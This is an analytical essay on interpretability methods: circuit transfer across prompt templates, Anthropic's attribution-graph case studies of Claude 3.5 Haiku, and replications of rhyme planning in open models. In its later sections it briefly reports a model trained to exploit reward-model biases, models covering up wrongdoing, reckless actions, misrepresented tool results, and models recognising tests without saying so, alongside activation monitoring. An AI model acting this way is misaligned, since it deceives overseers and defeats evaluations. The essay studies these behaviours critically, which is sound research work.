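One of the largest drops in score came on an entity-binding task in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with eight objects in eight boxes. On prompts about the eighth object, the circuit found on those prompts scored 0.93, while the circuit found on prompts about the first object scored 0.27. (The paper's main text gives 0.93 as the first-object circuit's score on its own prompts, but the full results give 0.80.) The eighth-object circuit showed no drop on first-object prompts, where it scored 1.22.

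The 32% rate of two-way transfer is not a reliable estimate for circuits in general. Of the 136 pairs, 101 come from entity binding, and the pairs are far from independent, since eight positions alone make 28 pairs per model. Some failures are also mild. In Llama, the circuit for sentences with three names counted as a failure on sentences with an inserted filler clause even though it scored 0.91, compared with 0.98 for the local circuit.

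Other asymmetries may come from the search method. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on BABA prompts scored 0.89 on the filler sentences, while the circuit found on the filler sentences themselves scored only 0.56. So the search can evidently miss a better circuit for the prompts it is run on.

The failures caused by changing names to letters are harder to explain away. They occurred in both directions in all three models, with shortfalls of 8 to 27 points. These three pairs, one per model, make up most of the two-way failures on the name task. In GPT-2 small, where the original circuit was found, none of the seven pairs of name-task variants transferred both ways.

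### What an average over prompts can hide

Rai, Geva and Yao also mixed prompts from two unrelated tasks in equal numbers and searched for a single circuit. In Llama, a mixture of addition and entity binding produced a circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. The circuits found on each task separately were nearly useless on the other task. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. About 98% of the mixed circuit's connections appeared in at least one of the two separate circuits, so the search had apparently merged two mechanisms, which could not be seen from the mixed circuit's scores.

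Merging does not always happen. With a cruder search method, seven of nine mixtures followed the same pattern. In one of the two exceptions, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding, so it effectively covered only addition.

Standard search methods can merge mechanisms used on different prompts into one circuit, because they average each connection's importance over all prompts before choosing which connections to keep. A connection that matters a lot on only half the prompts can still rank high overall. Averages can also mislead in tests of single components, as they do with steering vectors. An average effect of 1 can come from an effect of 2 on half the prompts and none on the rest, so the average can support a hypothesis that is false for half the prompts.

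*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal forum note, describes a learned feature that seemed important to the name task when the researchers tested it on all the prompts together. Its activations showed that it was involved only in BABA prompts. The full results of Rai, Geva and Yao contain a similar case. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on both name orders together scored 0.73 on the combined test prompts, but 0.76 on BABA prompts and only 0.40 on ABBA prompts. The combined score is close to the higher one, probably because a ratio of averages gives more weight to prompts on which the full model shows a large effect.

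The forum note recommends reporting the variance alongside the mean. That would show that scores vary, but not which prompts cause the variation. Dropping prompts until the variance looks small would be another way of selecting on the result. Reporting a separate score for each template is more informative, if the researcher chose the templates beforehand.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found that the ratio for a single prompt can become extreme when the full model shows almost no effect on that prompt, because the denominator is then close to zero. On one prompt, a circuit of 31 connections came within 0.27 of the ideal score of 1, while a larger circuit missed it by about 80. An extreme score on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the circuit fails there, and researchers should also check the difference in margins before dividing.

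Rai, Geva and Yao propose grouping the prompts by which connections matter on each one, then finding one circuit per group. This separated prompts from different tasks completely but was less reliable within a task. The grouped circuits showed a clear division in four of the seven pairs that had failed to transfer either way, compared with two when the researchers split the prompts at random. For the other pairs, grouping was not consistently better than a random split.

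### Conflicting evidence from grammar and arithmetic

Wu and colleagues also studied subject-verb agreement, in which a model should prefer "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". They found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Circuits also differed between templates in the name task and in a task about comparing years.

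Wu and colleagues argue from this that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in countless ways. The evidence doesn't establish this, because countless templates may share a handful of circuits, and researchers could then still cover most of those circuits. Testing more templates would help show whether the number of groups keeps growing.

Circuits can also transfer despite low overlap. In the results of Rai, Geva and Yao, Llama's circuits for "10 + 50 =" and "What is the addition of 20 and 40?" had an overlap of 0.35, so 35% of the connections in either circuit were in both. Each still scored at least 0.90 on the other's prompts. The circuits for names and letters in the same model had a slightly higher overlap, 0.38, but failed in both directions. Even two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant's prompts had an overlap of only 0.58.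 Wu and colleagues do report one practical failure, in which they used one prompt's circuit to push the model towards a plural verb on another prompt and the model moved towards the singular.

The best evidence on the other side also comes from subject-verb agreement. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head in Pythia-1B, using only sentences like the one about the cabinet. They measured the circuit's necessity as the share of the model's preference for the right verb that disappears when the circuit's activations are set to averages. They measured its sufficiency as how far the preference moves towards the other verb when the circuit receives activations from the matching sentence, in which the subject is switched between singular and plural.

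| Test sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase, as in the search | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing between subject and verb | 67% | 78% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

The circuit also worked under most smaller changes to the templates and with new subjects and verbs, though it failed when the researchers appended an adverb. They built it partly by hand and made several judgement calls, but evaluated it on separate prompts. The Wikipedia result is especially useful because those 80 sentences did not come from a template.

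The two agreement studies could both be right, because they used different models and looked for different things. Wu and colleagues compared whole sets of connections, which can differ a great deal even if every route passes through the same few components. Yao and colleagues looked for a small set of components that controls the outcome, and they say other parts of the model also carry some of the information. Looking for a similar set of components in GPT-2 small, and testing it on both template groups, would show whether both studies are right.

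Arithmetic offers a way to predict when a circuit will carry over to reworded prompts. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. For each format, they identified the 1% of neurons that contributed most to a model's answers. Models whose English and digit sets overlapped more tended to be more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and was not statistically significant for Italian. With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval for the English correlation is wide, from about 0.34 to 0.92.

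The model almost always got an individual worded problem wrong when the problem barely engaged the digit circuit. It was more likely to be right when the problem did engage the circuit, but it still often failed. Researchers can measure this engagement without knowing the correct answers, so they could use it to flag prompts on which a known circuit probably isn't working as usual.

### What a circuit from one template supports

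A circuit found on one template supports a claim about that template, in that model, under the test the researchers used. For the original name circuit, the claim is roughly that 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small preserve 87% of the average margin between the right and wrong names, on sentences from 15 templates that repeat only the wrong name. Nainani and colleagues give good grounds for applying the same list of heads to sentences that repeat both names. The three-step procedure does not explain the model's behavior on those sentences, because it would leave no name to output, yet the model usually finds the right one.

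The claim that GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects by removing repeated names is much broader. To support it, researchers would need to sample sentences from a defined population of prompts and score each wording and name order separately. They would also need to compare each score with that of a circuit found on the same prompts, because a score of 0.6 could mean that the old circuit has failed or that no circuit of that size does any better.

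The original finding still shows that the circuit exists, whatever the results on other templates. But anyone who wants to use a circuit to monitor or steer a model needs to test it on the wordings the model will receive, including those where the model makes mistakes.

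## Anthropic's case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku

A circuit averaged over thousands of sentences can hide differences between them. Researchers can avoid this by explaining one prompt at a time, but then their reason for picking each prompt matters a great deal. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues published single-prompt explanations for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model Anthropic had released the previous October. The subjects include arithmetic, medical diagnosis, refusals and a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. The researchers disclose a good deal about how they selected their examples, but not enough for readers to tell how common any of the mechanisms is.

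### From a prompt to a diagram

Lindsey and colleagues first trained a second network to stand in for Haiku's neurons. It has 30 million features, each of which reads the model's activations at one layer and can write to every later layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report that the network has a normalised error of about 22% in imitating the neurons in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method.

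For each prompt, the researchers then correct the imitation. They add "error nodes", which supply whatever the features fail to reproduce, and they copy Haiku's attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones. These corrections force the imitation to match Haiku's output on that prompt exactly, so the match is no evidence that the two reach the answer the same way.

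With the attention patterns fixed, the direct influence of one active feature on another is a simple product:

influence = a × w.

Here a is the first feature's activation and w is the strength of its connection to the second feature on this prompt. A feature with an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 2. A feature's total input is the sum of the contributions it receives, so the researchers can trace an answer back step by step. The resulting attribution graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt.

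Pruning keeps the parts of a graph that most influence the output. It typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the connections. For the published Haiku graphs, Lindsey and colleagues added another round of pruning, but first tagged some nodes of interest so that they would be kept. A node in a published graph may therefore not have been influential enough to be kept without a tag.

The researchers then label the remaining features and group them into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed. They call the process "inherently somewhat subjective". In one graph, their group for Michael Jordan and other celebrities includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan's name. They included it because it shares the aspect that matters on that prompt with the rest of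 the group.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

The graph for the Dallas prompt has both a path to "Austin" through Texas and a direct one, so Haiku may have worked out the state first, recalled a memorised sentence, or done both.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this by suppressing groups of features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas features and those that promote "Austin", but hardly affected the features for naming a capital. The model then named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened the features for naming a capital and left the Texas features largely unchanged. Directly suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

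To make the model answer "Sacramento", "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" swapped in California features from a second graph, whose prompt had Oakland in place of Dallas. It also tried other replacements, which had to be injected more strongly when the new place was not a US state.

The swap is better evidence than the suppressions, because many kinds of damage could stop a model from saying "Austin" but few would make it say "Sacramento". The swap also seems harder to achieve. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), which compares an automatic method with a human-curated version of the Dallas case, reports that suppression is easy and steering is hard.

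The Texas features promote "Austin" directly as well as through later features, so the California features may also carry some information about Sacramento itself. Researchers could test this by activating the California features on a prompt that asks for something other than a capital, such as a state's largest city. If this still made "Sacramento" a more likely answer, replacing the Texas features with the California ones would be weaker evidence for a separate second step.

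The experiment is still good evidence that Haiku used an intermediate representation of Texas on this prompt. It can't show how often Haiku does this, and researchers have since retested the capital question on 100 prompts.

### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the share is hard to quantify precisely. They warn that their sample is biased because they chose their examples from these successes. They add that even for these examples, the published account covers only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic's public summary repeats this limitation and adds that some of the visible mechanisms may be artifacts of the tools.

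The Anthropic researchers also ask whether the method revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed. Their "subjective answer is yes", but they did not formally preregister hypotheses or make a blinded comparison. In their study of misleading written reasoning, they had a clear guess about the result before they looked at the graphs.

Anthropic's case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku do not report how many prompts the team tried, how it chose them, who decided whether an insight was satisfying, or by what rule. The last two omissions matter because reading an attribution graph takes skill. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announces a later tool, acknowledges that attribution graphs and similar methods "don't speak for themselves". Two trained readers might disagree about which graphs are satisfying, and nobody outside the team can check its judgments.

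A reader cannot calculate the uncertainty around "a quarter" without the number of prompts. Five successes in 20 prompts would give a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 47%, while 50 in 200 would give about 20% to 31%. Both intervals assume that the prompts were randomly sampled from a defined population. There is no such population here, so even with the exact count, a reader could not estimate how well the method works on the prompts that Haiku's users send.

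The quarter also measures how often the method succeeds, not how common a mechanism is. Suppose researchers trace 100 two-step questions, can read 25 of the graphs, and find the two-step mechanism in all 25. The mechanism's true share could be anywhere from 25% to 100%, because the other 75 graphs can't be read. Readers can't make even this calculation for a single behaviour from the published figure, because it pools every kind of prompt. The success rate could be 60% for questions about geography and 5% for refusals.

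Prompts whose graphs can't be interpreted are unlikely to resemble those whose graphs can. Ameisen and colleagues describe failures that follow from the design of the method. When Haiku correctly chose option B on a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year, because that step depended on attention patterns. When Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, the researchers could not trace why, because almost all the nodes over the scrambled text were error nodes. Published case studies will therefore tend to under-represent behaviour that depends on attention or on unusual text.

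Examining another prompt also takes little time. Lindsey and colleagues write that a trained reader can spot the key mechanisms in a good graph in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within an hour or two. At a success rate of one in four, ten independent attempts have a 94% chance of producing at least one good example.

Some of the case studies do include counts. One concerns a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Lindsey and colleagues found that a feature for those biases was active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the dialogue format. Five related features were active in between 19% and 100% of the dialogues. Lindsey and colleagues also report finding features for planned words in about half of the poems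 they investigated. These numbers are much more informative than a single graph, and they show that counting is practical even in exploratory work.

### What the interventions test

Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groupings before the interventions, so they could not rename a feature to fit the result. They also tried to choose their cases before running the interventions, which reduces the risk that they kept a case because its intervention worked.

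The researchers could still choose the layer and strength of each intervention. Ameisen and colleagues say they typically try several layers and use the one with the largest effect, and they call their choice of strength "somewhat ad-hoc". In one experiment, they made Haiku give synonyms of "small" instead of antonyms by activating synonym features at six times their normal level, though the change took effect at about four times that level. Picking the largest effect makes a feature look more powerful than it is, but this selection is less likely to produce an answer as specific as "Sacramento". Researchers could avoid the problem by choosing the settings on a few prompts and applying them unchanged to held-out prompts.

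Some apparent confirmations are automatic. Suppose a graph shows feature A exciting feature B, which excites feature C, which promotes a word. To intervene on A, the researchers change its contribution up to a chosen layer and hold the neurons' outputs in those layers at the altered values. If B reads from within that range, its response follows from the same arithmetic that produced the connection in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues say such direct effects are "nearly forced to be confirmed", and that the real test is whether C and the final word also change.

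In the Dallas case, the Texas features may therefore have weakened partly or wholly automatically when the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, but the change in the model's answer was not automatic. Lindsey and colleagues also regard effects on the model's output as the most important validation.

The researchers also report results that did not fit their expectations. They had identified features that seemed to make Haiku decline questions about unfamiliar people, but activating the "unknown name" features did not make it refuse to say which sport Michael Jordan plays. Ameisen and colleagues give another example, from Haiku's answer to 36 + 59. When they suppressed features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, from 6 and 6, but the model answered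 91. If they had published only the first result, it would have seemed to strongly confirm a rule that the second result contradicts.

A label set early can still be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues first took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", based on the texts that activated it, but it detected that one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. They could correct the mistake because they could check all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Refusals and medical questions can't be listed completely, so a similar mistake there would be much harder to notice.

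Ameisen and colleagues ran a more systematic check on 20 prompts, in a paper that mainly evaluates a smaller, 18-layer model. They switched off each feature in turn and compared the effects on later features with those predicted from the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked the effects perfectly. In separate tests, the stand-in and the real model responded similarly one layer after a change but differed more in later layers. The graphs are therefore a better guide to nearby effects than to long chains, and the 20 prompts do not establish how accurate the graphs are for Haiku.

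### The microscope defence and its limits

Lindsey and colleagues argue that the best way to judge their method is through qualitative investigations, just as people judge a microscope by the discoveries it makes possible. This is a reasonable defence of their claims that particular mechanisms exist. A tool that reveals an unexpected mechanism in one prompt in four is useful to a researcher looking for mechanisms, provided the findings survive testing.

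Successes selected from an unknown number of prompts cannot establish how the model usually behaves, but the paper also makes some claims of this kind. For example, its introduction says that Haiku "routinely uses multiple intermediate reasoning steps" before it answers, which is a claim about prevalence.

Selection matters even more when researchers look for danger and find none. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would be quite likely to miss the computation that matters, so a failure to find problems would be only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous. Suppose a method detects a quarter of dangerous models and never flags a safe one. If a model had a 10% chance of being dangerous before the test, a clean result would lower that to 7.7%. Readers can't calculate the real detection rate from published successes alone, because it also depends on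 how many problems the method missed.

### Examples and counts in 2026

Some later case studies report how many cases they tested and how many worked. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) tests whether attribution graphs can identify which of 12 paragraphs of instructions matters most for a user's question. The researchers used eight questions, and attribution to the intended paragraph rose for all eight with each of the three kinds of network they tried. However, Claude wrote the instructions and the questions, and designed each question to trigger one paragraph, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary conversations, where several instructions may matter at once.

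Anthropic also uses interpretability in its system cards, which report on the capabilities and safety of new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 combines automated audits of thousands of transcripts with case studies of specific behaviours, such as misrepresenting tool results and unexpectedly switching languages. The company used attribution graphs and features, among other methods, to investigate particular behaviours. Starting from a worrying behaviour is better for safety work than starting from a prompt that gives a readable graph. Selection bias can still enter afterwards if investigators report only the incidents their tools could explain.

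Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) adds large-scale monitoring of the model's activations on training transcripts. It also presents "prototypical examples" of overly aggressive actions and two cases in which the model covered up wrongdoing. Calling an example prototypical implies that it resembles most of the others. To check that, a reader needs to know how many incidents the company found and how it chose these examples.

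*White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview methods, describes an automated pipeline that flags transcripts using a 99th-percentile threshold. If the threshold is computed from the same transcripts, the pipeline will flag about 1% of them regardless of how the model behaves, so the share flagged does not measure the rate of misbehaviour. Estimating that rate requires the share of flagged transcripts that contain real misconduct and the same share in a random sample of the rest.

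Researchers have done the most thorough counting on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a tool that translates activations into English to look for cases in which Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so. The website Noqta reports that the tool flagged this in about 16% of tasks involving destructive code, 26% of prompts from a coding benchmark, and under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. Someone who saw only a benchmark example could greatly overestimate how often this happens in ordinary use. The lowest figure is the least certain, because a tool with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag a similar share of conversations even if the model never recognised a test.

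General interpretability claims still appear without such figures. In the summary of its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic writes that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions, and that interpretability analyses indicate "it is aware that these actions are transgressive". That sentence could apply to nearly every reckless action the company examined or only some.

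## Planning ahead in rhymed couplets, retested on more poems and models

One of the Haiku case studies is about rhyme. A model could improvise, writing most of a line before choosing a rhyming word, or it could plan, choosing the ending first and then writing towards it. Lindsey and colleagues expected improvisation but found signs of planning. Several groups have since looked for the same mechanism in open models. Their results seem to conflict, partly because the groups define planning differently.

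### The carrot and the rabbit

The prompt was a request for a rhyming couplet with the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the attribution graph for "rabbit", features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The line break is its own token, and those word features were active there, before Haiku had written any of the second line.

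To test this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a "green" feature from another poem, at one token at a time. This affected the last word only at the line break. They also traced the word "like", in the middle of the second line, and found that the "rabbit" features promoted it through features for comparisons. When they suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote the line without the comparison, describing the hunger as "a powerful habit".

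Those experiments all use one poem. Lindsey and colleagues also activated "rabbit" and "green" features in 25 randomly sampled poems, and the line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases. The random sampling helps, but the result shows only that activating a word feature can control the ending, not that Haiku had activated one by itself in those poems. The scoring is also a little unclear, since one of the lines they display for "rabbit" ends in "hare".

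The finding combines four claims that could fail separately: the model has information about its rhyme well before writing it, that information is located at the line break, the model uses it to choose the words leading up to the rhyme, and all this happens often.

### Steering the rhyme in 23 open models

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence from Haiku as "a small number of persuasive examples". (The project's page on Manifund, a funding site, mentions only "a single prompt", which overlooks the 25 poems.) To measure planning across many poems and models, they split it into two parts. Forward planning means that activations early in the text encode something about a later word, such as its sound. Backward planning means that the model uses this information to produce the words in between. They count planning as successful if the early information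 affects which final word appears and the words in between make that word more likely.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each of 10 rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "king". Maar and colleagues used 85 lines per family to build steering vectors and kept 20 for testing. They tested 23 Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters.

To steer a model from rhyme family A to rhyme family B, they averaged its activations at one position over the training lines of each family and scaled up the difference:

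v = 1.5 × (average for B − average for A).

They added the steering vector v at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break, and let the model write the second line. After a first line ending in "wing", for example, Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards words that rhyme with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They generated 1,000 steered couplets for each of 20 pairs of rhyme families.

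Steering at the last word worked in all 23 models. In most of them, steered lines ended in the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines ended in the original one, and only the models that were worst at rhyming fell well short. Maar and colleagues chose the layer and position where steering worked best, so these rates are best cases. The rates are also a poor basis for ranking the models, because the same multiplier steers them by very different amounts. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found that the difference between the two averages had a length of 4.0 in a small Llama model and 116.1 in a small Gemma model.

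This is strong evidence that rhyme information at the end of the first line controls the end of the second, but weaker evidence of planning. If a model improvises, and uses the sound stored at "wing" only when it reaches the rhyme, changing that sound would redirect it just as well. Under Maar and colleagues' definition, the stored sound counts as forward planning because it is a property of the coming word. If planning means settling on a particular word, showing it would take more evidence.

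The open models show less sign of planning for specific words. Maar and colleagues tried to steer one couplet, whose first line ended in "tight", towards either "night" or "light". The probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. Maar and colleagues suggest that this kind of planning may emerge only in larger models.

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot prompt to Gemma-2-2B Instruct, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They call a feature a planning feature only if it promotes a specific later word and if suppressing it early changes the next token, changes something else along the way, and removes the later word from the text. No feature in the model met both criteria. Features that promote "habit" had an effect only at the last step, so Nainani and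 colleagues concluded that the model was improvising.

Nainani and colleagues did find features for sounds, including "et". A model that carries a sound forward and picks the word only at the end of the line will fail their test for planning but can pass Maar and colleagues' test. The dispute over whether small models plan rhymes is therefore largely about what counts as planning, although Nainani and colleagues also tested only one poem. In every model that Maar and colleagues tried, the end of the first line holds rhyme information that the model later uses.

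### Readable at the line break, but rarely used there

Activations can contain information that has no effect on what the model writes. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something, such as the coming rhyme word, from the activations at one position. They need an intervention to find out whether the model uses the information. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) illustrates the difference with a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, even though the model needs no plan to produce them.

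In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) ran both kinds of test on the same models. They trained their probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on another 200. In ordinary text, probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than a guess based on word frequency. In couplets, the rhyme word came about eight tokens after the line break on average, and probes at the line break did far better. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break also clearly beat probes one token later. In Gemma 3, that advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest.

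For the causal test, Ma and Rui used pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word of the first line, such as "doom" and "dread". They patched activations from the "dread" run into the "doom" run and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "dread". The table gives results for some of their models when they patched every layer at once.

| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
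|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In the large Qwen and Llama models, a probe could identify the rhyme from the activations at the line break, but replacing all of those activations had almost no effect. Attention may copy the sound of the preceding word to the line break without any later computation using it there.

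Gemma-3-27B behaves differently. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, the last word controlled the rhyme in the early layers, but around layer 30 its influence faded and the line break's grew. The effect at the line break peaked at layer 33, where patching produced the new rhyme in 63% of lines (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). Patching just five attention heads by a stricter method gave 57%.

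The main patching result comes from five prompt pairs, with 20 samples from each. At layer 33, the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%, and an interval calculated by resampling only five pairs is likely to be too narrow. Testing more pairs could change the 63% figure considerably, but it probably wouldn't overturn the basic finding about Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui also steered the model between ten rhyme families, and steering at the line break produced the new rhyme 85% to 95% of the time. Maar and colleagues also found a pronounced effect at the line break in the same model.

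Maar and colleagues found another strong effect at the line break in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. Size alone can't explain which models use the line break, since Gemma 2 9B does and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters doesn't. The two open models with a strong effect are both Gemma models, and nobody has yet worked out what in their design or training accounts for it.

Even in these models, the last word of the first line matters as well as the line break. Maar and colleagues blocked Gemma 3 27B from attending to the last word, to the line break, or to both. The model still rhymed well when it could attend to either one, but not when both were blocked. This is compatible with the Haiku experiment, in which only the line break had any effect, because Lindsey and colleagues moved features for whole words from token to token and did not analyse the last word's own activations.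 According to their graph, the sound features on "it" activate the candidate words, so changing those features should change the rhyme too. The Haiku result locates the planned word at the line break, but does not show where else the model stores the sound.

### A replication that found a different position

Jacopin's work on small models shows that a replication can easily reproduce the pattern of a result without reproducing the underlying finding. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) originally reported that the planning site from the Haiku study also appeared in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Jacopin suppressed features for one rhyme and activated a feature for another at each token in turn. As in Haiku, the intervention worked at only one token. In Gemma, intervening at that token raised the probability of "around" to 46%.

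But that token was the last one in the prompt, immediately before the rhyme word. In July 2026, Jacopin added a note saying that the line break had no effect in these models, and that the replication reproduced the single peak but not its location. An intervention just before a word affects that word most directly, so a peak there is compatible with improvisation. Random features also tended to have their largest effect at the last token, though that effect was much smaller.

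In the later paper, Jacopin gave the models a chance to plan by ending the prompt at a line break, with a whole line left to write, and activated the feature for "around" at that point. In Gemma, "around" became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples. The number of lines ending in the new rhyme rose from 21 without the intervention to 38 with it, but some of those 38 repeated "around" at the end. Among lines that did not contain "around", the number fell from 17 to zero. Jacopin chose this stricter count after seeing the results, but all six ways of counting led to the same conclusion.

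The features could have been the problem, so Jacopin also replaced all the activations at the line break in Gemma 2 2B with those from a poem that differed only in the word to rhyme with. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change, a difference that could be due to chance. This fits Ma and Rui's near-zero results for small models but has no bearing on Haiku, which is far larger.

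Jacopin's tests also show how much a result can depend on one hand-picked feature. In a small Qwen model, replacing the injected feature with another raised the target word's probability from 3.5 times its baseline to 33,860 times. That probability was still only 0.9%, so reporting only the ratio would make a very weak effect look enormous.

The claim about the line break has therefore held in some models and failed in most. Ma and Rui found both outcomes with the same prompts and method, so the disagreement comes mainly from differences between the models.

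### Words that lead up to the rhyme

Backward planning is the most striking part of the Haiku finding and the hardest to measure. If steering changes the middle of a line, the new words might prepare for the new rhyme, or they might have changed without helping to set it up.

Maar and colleagues took a finished second line, removed its last word, and deleted the first line so that the model could not see what it was supposed to rhyme with. They then had the model fill in the last word. Given "And stood for years, enduring every", a model might still produce "trick". In all 23 models, the new word fit the original rhyme family more often than expected by chance. Lines steered toward a new rhyme produced that rhyme at nearly the same rate as ordinary lines produced theirs.

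This shows that a line's wording helps predict its rhyme, but subject matter could explain part of the effect. Lines that end in "night" or "light" often mention darkness or the sky, and a second line on the same subject will make "night" a likely ending whether or not the model planned it.

Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard, under which a model plans only if its representation of a future word or concept causes the model both to end with that word or concept and to write a context in which it fits. Ameisen also worked on the Haiku study, so this is not a fully independent check, but it used five open Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, and a new set of 985 first lines on 43 topics.

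Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and activated those from another couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a respectable rate given that they rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time without steering. Hanna and Ameisen then removed the last word from the original and steered lines and had the model complete both while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If steering had made the model write towards that rhyme, the steered line should have been easier to complete with it, but the new rhyme was about equally likely after either line.

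When the researchers repeated this without steering, the original lines led to the original rhyme almost every time, and the steered lines did so only about 60% of the time. The choice of couplets weakens this as evidence that the original wording suited the original rhyme. The researchers had included only couplets that the model had already rhymed correctly, which, as they note, inflates the score for the original lines.

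Both studies include Qwen3 models, so the conflict comes from how each group tested backward planning. Maar and colleagues tested whether a line suggests its rhyme more than chance would predict, while Hanna and Ameisen tested whether it suits that rhyme better than a line written for a different one. A line can pass the first, easier test and fail the second, as we would expect if backward planning were weak.

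The mechanisms found in Qwen3 and Gemma 2 9B also suggest that the models do most of the preparation late in the second line. In Qwen3, features that recognise the approaching end of a line make the model attend back to the first line and fetch its rhyme sound. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry the rhyme information forward. Replacing only those heads' output reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on word choice in four example couplets. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they usually affect the output only near the end of the second line.

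The evidence for planning is clearer over very short distances. After "Someone who handles financial records is", Qwen3-14B has to choose "a" or "an" before it can write "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen found that features for "accountant" were already active and helped promote "an". Switching such features off made "an" less likely. The two smallest models always chose "a". These experiments support the claim that models prepare for a word they have not yet written, but over one token rather than a line of verse.

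### How often models plan

None of these studies shows how often Haiku plans its rhymes. Lindsey and colleagues found no features for planned words in roughly half of the poems. Haiku may not have planned in those poems, or their tools may have missed the features. Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the experiment, because the model's weights are not public.

The open-model studies don't show how often models plan, either. Steering success measures how reliably an intervention changes the rhyme, and a model could be easy to steer but rarely plan unaided. Hanna and Ameisen come closer to a count. They analyzed couplets that Qwen3 had rhymed correctly, and in only a small minority did they find features for a specific word that became active shortly before it, such as a "night" feature before "in the night".

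Nainani and colleagues did count cases, but in programming problems rather than poems. They took the first 60 problems that Gemma-2-2B Instruct could solve from a standard set, and labelled 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. Planning accounts for 54% of the labelled problems but only 22% of all 60, because the other 36 received neither label. They also found that the model switched between planning and improvisation from one token to the next within a single problem, so the rate of planning per problem would differ from the rate per token even if every problem were labelled.

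## What medicine and neuropsychology require of a single case

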